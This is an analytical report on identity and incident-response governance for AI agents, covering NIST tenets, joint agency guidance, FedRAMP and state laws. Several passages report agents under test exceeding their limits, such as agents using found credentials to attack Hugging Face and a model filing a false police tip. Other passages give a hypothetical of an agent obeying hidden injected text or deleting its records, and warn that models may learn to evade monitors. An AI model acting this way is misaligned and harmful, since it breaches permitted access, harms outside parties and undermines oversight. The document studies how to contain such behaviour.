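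Proposals differ on what an AI agent's identity should be tied to. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) favours the agent's hardware, environment and organization, while Pindrop (2026), which sells voice security, emphasizes verifying the human who delegated the task. These approaches are compatible, but tying identity to hardware is awkward when an agent can move or be copied. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, found that agents have no fixed location, can exist for seconds and are easy to copy. The group had planned to extend its risk framework for human identities to agents but wrote a separate one instead.

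NIST responded on October 27 with ten principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have a distinct identity traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Humans should become involved as the stakes rise. The agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions, and the system that sets the agent's permissions should be separate from the model that chooses its actions. This last principle matters most for a language model, because text that misleads the model should not be able to change the agent's permissions.

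NIST acknowledges that current products and standards don't yet satisfy every tenet. It plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide with example designs, but in November 2026 the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments".

### The incidents of summer 2026

While NIST was collecting comments, agents under test at leading developers reached other organizations' systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the cases affected an outside party.

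In some of Anthropic's tests, the models were told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the machines connected to the internet. OpenAI intended about 1,200 of its agents to work in isolation, but they could communicate, and some found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 took part in an attack on the platform, according to Biometric Update's account of an investigation by the evaluator METR.

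Anthropic reported in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Both companies thus replaced a boundary they had assumed with one they could enforce, since telling a model that it is offline does not disconnect the machine.

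### Ten practices in five stages

On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued advice on such events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The advice is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The examples in the table draw on a fuller account of the practices in the National Law Review.

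| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Limit each agent's access; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, its supporting software, the machines and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Save checkpoints and refused requests; revoke credentials the agent obtained |
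| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Give victims a timeline |

Three of the technical controls would limit an agent even if it behaved badly: least privilege, single-use infrastructure and a network allowlist. With single-use infrastructure, the developer creates machines for one run and destroys them afterwards, so nothing an agent leaves behind can help a later one. All traffic the allowlist permits should pass through a monitored gateway. A coding agent that needs software packages could get them from an internal copy instead of the open internet.

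The agencies advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", a much more demanding assumption than the usual one for employees. The assumption also applies to monitors, so a developer should treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it, and have humans and models from a different family check important findings.

Recovering from an incident during training is more complicated than it is for ordinary software, because the model may learn from the incident. Penalizing the model each time a monitor catches it might teach it to evade the monitor rather than stop the behaviour. The agencies therefore call for recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect, though they don't claim to know a reliable method.

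The Vanguard USA reports that senior leaders should approve the remaining risk before a run starts or resumes. This makes a named person accountable for the test environment, which would have helped when a developer and its partner each misunderstood what the other had set up.

### An agent misled by injected text

The agencies' central term is "SI control incident", an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise explicit or implicit limits an operator set on the task or on human oversight. An event can qualify even if no outsider is harmed. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target.

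"Uninstructed" in this definition excludes actions instructed by attackers as well as those instructed by the operator. Suppose the medicines company's agent reads a supplier's product sheet with a hidden command to email the liver report to an outside address, and obeys it. Because the agent followed an instruction, NIST, NSA and CISA would not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident. It is still a cybersecurity incident, because the company has lost confidential data. If the agent had sent the same report to the same address without any hidden command, perhaps to get a second opinion on the findings, that would be a control incident.

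To tell whether training has produced a model that ignores its limits, a developer needs a record that excludes attacks. An attack may call for better protection from untrusted text, whereas a model that exceeds its limits unprompted may need different training.

The distinction is much less useful on the day of the incident. The company sees only that the report has gone, and may need days to find the command hidden in white text on a white page. It should stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save the logs in either case, so it is better off classifying the event afterwards. Mixed cases are also likely. If the agent obeys the hidden command and then decides on its own to delete the record of the email, the deletion could be a control incident even though the email was not.

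A message from another agent is harder to classify. If one agent under test proposes an attack and another joins in, the second has received something like an instruction. But treating the first as an "adversarial source" would exclude from the definition much of the coordinated misconduct that the agencies presumably want to capture. Their phrase "one or more" agents suggests that the group should count as the source, but the definition is not explicit.

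The TechRadar article objects to the exclusion of injected commands because organizations that only use agents may face them often. It also notes that the layers named for monitoring don't include identity, although a deployed agent acts through accounts and tokens. The writer's company sells incident response, but both criticisms seem fair for a business like the medicines company. They are weaker when applied to a document written mainly for developers' test sites.

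NIST may fill part of the gap by revising SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which seems to include injected commands, and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The plan follows a May 2026 workshop that had more than 400 participants and is summarized in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

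### Guidance written for human insiders

Guo and Tomlinson count agents among a data centre's potential insiders, and some of a company's rules for employees also work well for agents, including least privilege, logging and reviewing access when a job changes. However, an agent's job can change without the personnel department being told. Desai says a developer can create an agent in under a minute, and many companies keep no record of when agents appear, change or disappear. Kantara warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its permissions stay the same. A company should therefore review an agent's access whenever it replaces the underlying model, much as it would after promoting an employee.

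Vetting and deterrence work less well for AI agents than for employees. A background check covers years of an engineer's conduct, and she knows she could be fired and imprisoned for stealing model weights. An agent has no comparable history, and a developer has little reason to assume that the threat of punishment will restrain it. Testing is the closest substitute for vetting, and it is better in one respect, because a company can give an agent thousands of test tasks before granting it real access. However, the summer's incidents occurred during such tests, so the tests need containment too.

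Separation of duties needs a new interpretation for AI agents. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake and follow the same hidden command, so a company shouldn't count them as two people when a release needs two approvals. Two employees may also share a mistake, but they have different backgrounds and can be questioned separately. A human reviewer, or at least a different developer's model, is more independent than a second copy.

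Normal human behavior is also a poor baseline for spotting suspicious activity by agents. Rose and colleagues describe an alert for a personnel officer who opens far more files than usual, which works because her workload is steady. An agent might legitimately read 5,000 documents in ten minutes for one task and need only two for the next, so the alert threshold has to depend on the task. An agent's speed also leaves less time to respond. At ten requests a second, it could make 350 requests in the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for stopping a job.

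An AI agent can be harder to stop than an employee, who can usually be stopped by disabling her account. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from NIST workshop participants that disconnecting an agent's machine may not be enough if the agent has already started work in other services. In that case, the company also has to revoke the agent's tokens everywhere and look for helpers, scheduled jobs and new accounts.

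Investigators can ask an agent why it acted, but they should check its answer against logs it couldn't edit. They may also be unable to reproduce the incident, because the same model can act differently under similar conditions. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim could delete the record of an agent's access before learning of it. A TechRadar article cites delays of 72 days before Anthropic detected a false police tip from one of its models, 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach, and roughly four months before Google confirmed one.

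## How voluntary guidance becomes a requirement

Like most of NIST's guidance, the federal advice on agents binds a private firm only if a contract or a law requires it.

### Selling cloud services to federal agencies

The White House budget office created FedRAMP in December 2011 to give agencies a standard way of assessing cloud services, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The programme makes many controls from SP 800-53 conditions of certification, so a provider that wants federal customers has to meet them.

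FedRAMP also specifies some details that NIST's controls leave open. For example, AU-10 calls for evidence of who performed certain actions, and FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires these to include adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. If the medicines company's agent deleted 40 files through a shared account, the company would struggle to show who had deleted them.

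A provider first chooses one of four certification classes. Class B corresponds to the old low level, C to moderate and D to high, according to GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes*. Class A is a lighter option for services that have recently passed another assessment, such as SOC 2, a common commercial audit. Under the current rules from FedRAMP (2026), the provider submits an overview of the service, a record of its security decisions and a sample of the reports it will publish later. For classes B to D, an independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP must have completed an assessment within the previous three months.

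FedRAMP's approval does not oblige any agency to use the service. Each agency issues its own authorization, and agencies can also approve a product without FedRAMP, as FedScoop reports in *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. In May 2026, FedRAMP renamed its decision a "certification", which makes it easier to distinguish from an agency's authorization.

A certification covers a particular service, not the company that sells it. Since November 2026, the programme's public marketplace has shown which outside products each service depends on and whether they are also certified. An agency that buys a certified chatbot therefore learns something about the machines that run it, but may learn nothing about the developer's training cluster, where an attacker could steal the same weights or poison the next version of the model.

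### From written descriptions to automated checks

FedRAMP (2025) described the programme as "operating in crisis" by late 2024. Final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, much longer than AI companies take to replace their models. Only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

FedRAMP has responded with a new process called 20x, which left its pilot stage in June 2026. Providers now show that they meet a set of Key Security Indicators instead of describing every control in prose. Each indicator summarizes a security capability and corresponds to several SP 800-53 controls. In FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), a single indicator on reviewing staff training covers at least 11 controls and enhancements. The process is still based on NIST's catalogue, but providers have more freedom in how they produce the evidence.

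Much of that evidence has to come from software that keeps testing the running system. The requirements rise with the class:

| Class | Automated checks for each indicator | Past results |
|---|---|---|
| A | Optional | Optional |
| B | At least one recommended | Recommended |
| C | At least two | Six months |
| D | At least four | 18 months |

A new service without that much history can still apply if it has the checks in place and agrees to keep the results.

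Suppose the medicines company has to show that people who leave lose their access. Under the older process, called Rev5, it could describe its procedure and let an assessor examine a sample once a year. Under 20x, a program could compare the personnel list with the active accounts every night. If mistakes happen at random and a check runs every *d* days, a mistake goes unnoticed for *d*/2 days on average. The average delay therefore falls from about six months to 12 hours.

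Automated checks are an improvement, but they detect only the faults they were written to detect. The same nightly check would confirm that every account with access to the weights belongs to a current employee without detecting that one of those employees is copying the weights.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules compulsory from January 1, 2027, including for Rev5 services, and ends new Rev5 applications on June 11. Some of the rules are basic. For example, FedRAMP now tests certified providers' inboxes every quarter, because providers had been missing urgent messages in inboxes that nobody looked after. A provider that doesn't receive and deal with its messages loses its certification.

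### AI services at the front of the queue

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a provider had to show demand from at least five large agencies or get a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to offer role-based access control, keep customers' data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list.

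These criteria protect an agency's data from other customers and from being used to train the provider's models. They do not specifically address prompt injection or theft of the developer's weights. This omission is understandable in a scheme meant to protect federal information, but it means priority status is not evidence of good weight security.

The main AI services whose level is known are these:

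| Service | Level |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API Platform | 20x Moderate, April 2026 |
| Gemini for Government | 20x Class B (low), January 2026 |
| Claude models through Amazon Bedrock in AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP High |
| Gemini models through Google Vertex AI with Assured Workloads | FedRAMP High |

The first two entries come from OpenAI (2026) and FedRAMP's marketplace listing for *Gemini for Government*. The two High entries rest on weaker evidence from a vendor's guide. Precision Federal's *FedRAMP 20x* warns that coverage can depend on the region and the model. OpenAI's approval came during the pilot, since FedRAMP didn't grant its first full Class C certification under 20x until November.

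Claude and Gemini reach the high level through large clouds that already sold to the government. An agency may therefore choose a model based on which cloud it has already approved, and Precision Federal reports that the existing approval usually matters more than the model's quality.

### Defence contracts

The Defense Department adds its own scale for cloud services. Impact Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information, Level 5 for more sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems, and Level 6 for information classified up to secret. Precision Federal lists the Amazon and Google services above at Levels 4 and 5. Impact Levels are based on how sensitive the customer's information is, so they don't correspond to RAND's Security Levels, which are based on the attacker.

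A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to protect certain defence information on their own computers. The safeguards come from NIST's SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements based on SP 800-53 for organizations outside government. A firm that fine-tunes a model on controlled drawings of an aircraft part would have to protect those drawings under the clause, even though NIST itself has no authority over the firm.

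The US Department of Defense first let contractors attest to their own security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the department's inspector general audited a sample of contractors in 2019, some lacked multifactor authentication, managed known vulnerabilities badly or protected controlled information poorly. Under the current programme, CMMC 2.0, many contractors need an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

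### State and European law

State laws on advanced AI rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" and how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which can include NIST's documents.

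The law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that promised RAND's SL2 and delivered it could comply, while one that promised SL4 but reached only SL3 could be in breach despite having better security. This may encourage developers to promise less, though customers and journalists can at least compare their promises.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors need a standard to measure developers against, so NIST's overlays for AI could become important in Illinois if NIST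 finishes them in time.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter state which attackers their security should stop, and they must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. That minimum is closest to RAND's SL3. The code also covers other attackers whom a developer has reason to expect, so a developer whose model would attract foreign governments should aim higher.

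### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Federal policy has moved towards cooperation with developers. President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

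The order also called for a voluntary framework, due by August 1, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose some of those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

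An earlier, nearly identical draft of the order allowed 90 days for that period, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House abruptly postponed that draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the framework section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. National Law Review (2026) calls this an explicit prohibition, which slightly overstates it. The clause prevents officials from using this part of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but it can't stop Congress from passing one, and it doesn't repeal the state laws.

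NIST has a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead, while the Commerce Secretary is consulted through NIST's director. National Law Review predicts that the framework will shape future security standards for AI models. It may, but the classified test measures what a model could do to other people's computers, so it doesn't show how well a developer protects its own weights. The order's only compulsory security measures, such as the binding directives that CISA was to issue to civilian agencies, are for government systems.

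### A stolen key at an authorized provider

These routes do little for security if organizations can comply and still be easy to break into. The best-documented test of this is the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email. Microsoft was an established FedRAMP provider whose customers included the State and Commerce departments.

When someone logs in to an email service, an identity system issues a token, a small file signed with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for other people without knowing their passwords. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group that investigators linked to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

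Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped entirely that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Staff got no automatic alert that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had combined its lists of consumer and business keys without properly updating the software that told them apart, so the email service also accepted consumer keys for business accounts.

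From May 2023, the group used forged tokens to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included the US ambassador to China and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NIST.

The State Department detected the intrusion on June 15; Microsoft had not noticed it. The next day, a custom alert that the department's staff called "Big Yellow Taxi" flagged more suspicious access. The alert depended on a detailed log of mailbox activity that Microsoft then sold only as part of a premium service, so a department with a cheaper licence could have had no way to detect the same intruder.

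Microsoft invalidated the key in late June, then investigated 46 theories of how the group had got it. In September it publicly named a likely cause, a file saved when a computer crashed. It soon found that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The correction followed repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts. When the board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key was stolen.

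The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It based this partly on a comparison with other large cloud companies, which had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, relied as much as possible on "stateful" tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them. If *I* is the set of recorded tokens, the service accepts a token *t* only if

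signature(*t*) is valid and *t* ∈ *I*

A thief with the signing key can satisfy the first condition but not the second. The board also recommended replacing keys automatically and often, giving customers separate keys, and tying each token to one session so that a copied token won't work in another.

The board's most important finding for compliance was that government requirements did not consistently demand sound handling of keys and tokens. A provider that handled them poorly could still pass its assessments because the assessors had no clear reason to check. The board asked NIST to revise SP 800-53 to address this. It also wanted FedRAMP to re-examine old authorizations, hold special reviews after serious incidents, and make providers give customers access logs at no extra charge. NIST's guidance on tokens, IR 8587, was still a draft almost two years later.

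The same attack would defeat much of the access control described for AI. If a thief forged the medicines company's training-job credential, it would carry the right attributes, so the policy engine would apply every rule as written, log a "permit" and release the checkpoint.

The intrusion shows that FedRAMP certification is a poor guide to how well a provider can resist a capable state, the attacker that leading AI developers worry about most. One intrusion can't show that FedRAMP fails in general, because nobody publishes reports on the attacks that its controls stopped.

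### Evidence from other industries

Mitch and colleagues at RAND looked for lessons in security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that successful regimes need capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. Weakness in any of these tends to leave gaps.

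Checking compliance seems to matter a great deal. US health regulators at first relied mainly on organizations' self-assessments. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic protection for electronic records. The 2019 defence audits had similar findings. Even outside checks can be poor. Some approved scanners for the payment card industry missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates.

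Regulators also need enough staff. The health regulator oversees more than a million organizations. Its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while complaints and incidents rose.

Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways of governing security at AI developers:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
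| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings rest on judgement rather than measurement. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that public data on security performance were too limited to show which regimes produce the best results. The audits are decent evidence that independent checks reveal noncompliance, but much weaker evidence that compliance prevents break-ins, because nobody has compared break-in rates at similar organizations with and without the rules.

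### Should the standards be mandatory?

The first argument for mandatory standards is that developers tend to undercount the harm stolen weights can do to outsiders. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that slows its research to isolate its weights may lose ground to one that doesn't, whereas a common rule would slow both. In the similar case of electricity, the industry's reliability body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it. The body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005.

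Opponents of mandatory rules can point to the chemical sites programme, in which the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023. AI rules could become outdated much sooner. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a result, such as protection against insiders and organized criminals, and leaving the methods to developers. But inspectors would then have to judge whether unfamiliar methods work, which is harder than checking a list.

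The case for voluntary standards is strongest while the standards are unfinished. NIST has no public draft of an overlay for AI developers, so a law requiring them to follow one today would refer to a document that hasn't been published. Developers also know their systems better than regulators do, and detailed rules could favour large companies that can afford compliance departments, or foreign rivals that don't have to follow them.

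Foreign competition is a weaker argument against requirements than it seems, because poor security could let rivals steal the finished model. The lack of a finished standard is a good reason not to mandate specific controls yet, but it doesn't justify taking developers at their word. Self-reporting failed in health care and defence contracting, and an inspector can already test whether a developer keeps the commitments in its published framework.

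Independent checks therefore seem the most useful thing to require first. They suit AI better than they suit most industries because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A small team could visit all of these companies every year, if the government or the auditing firms could hire people good enough to find what the companies' own engineers had missed.
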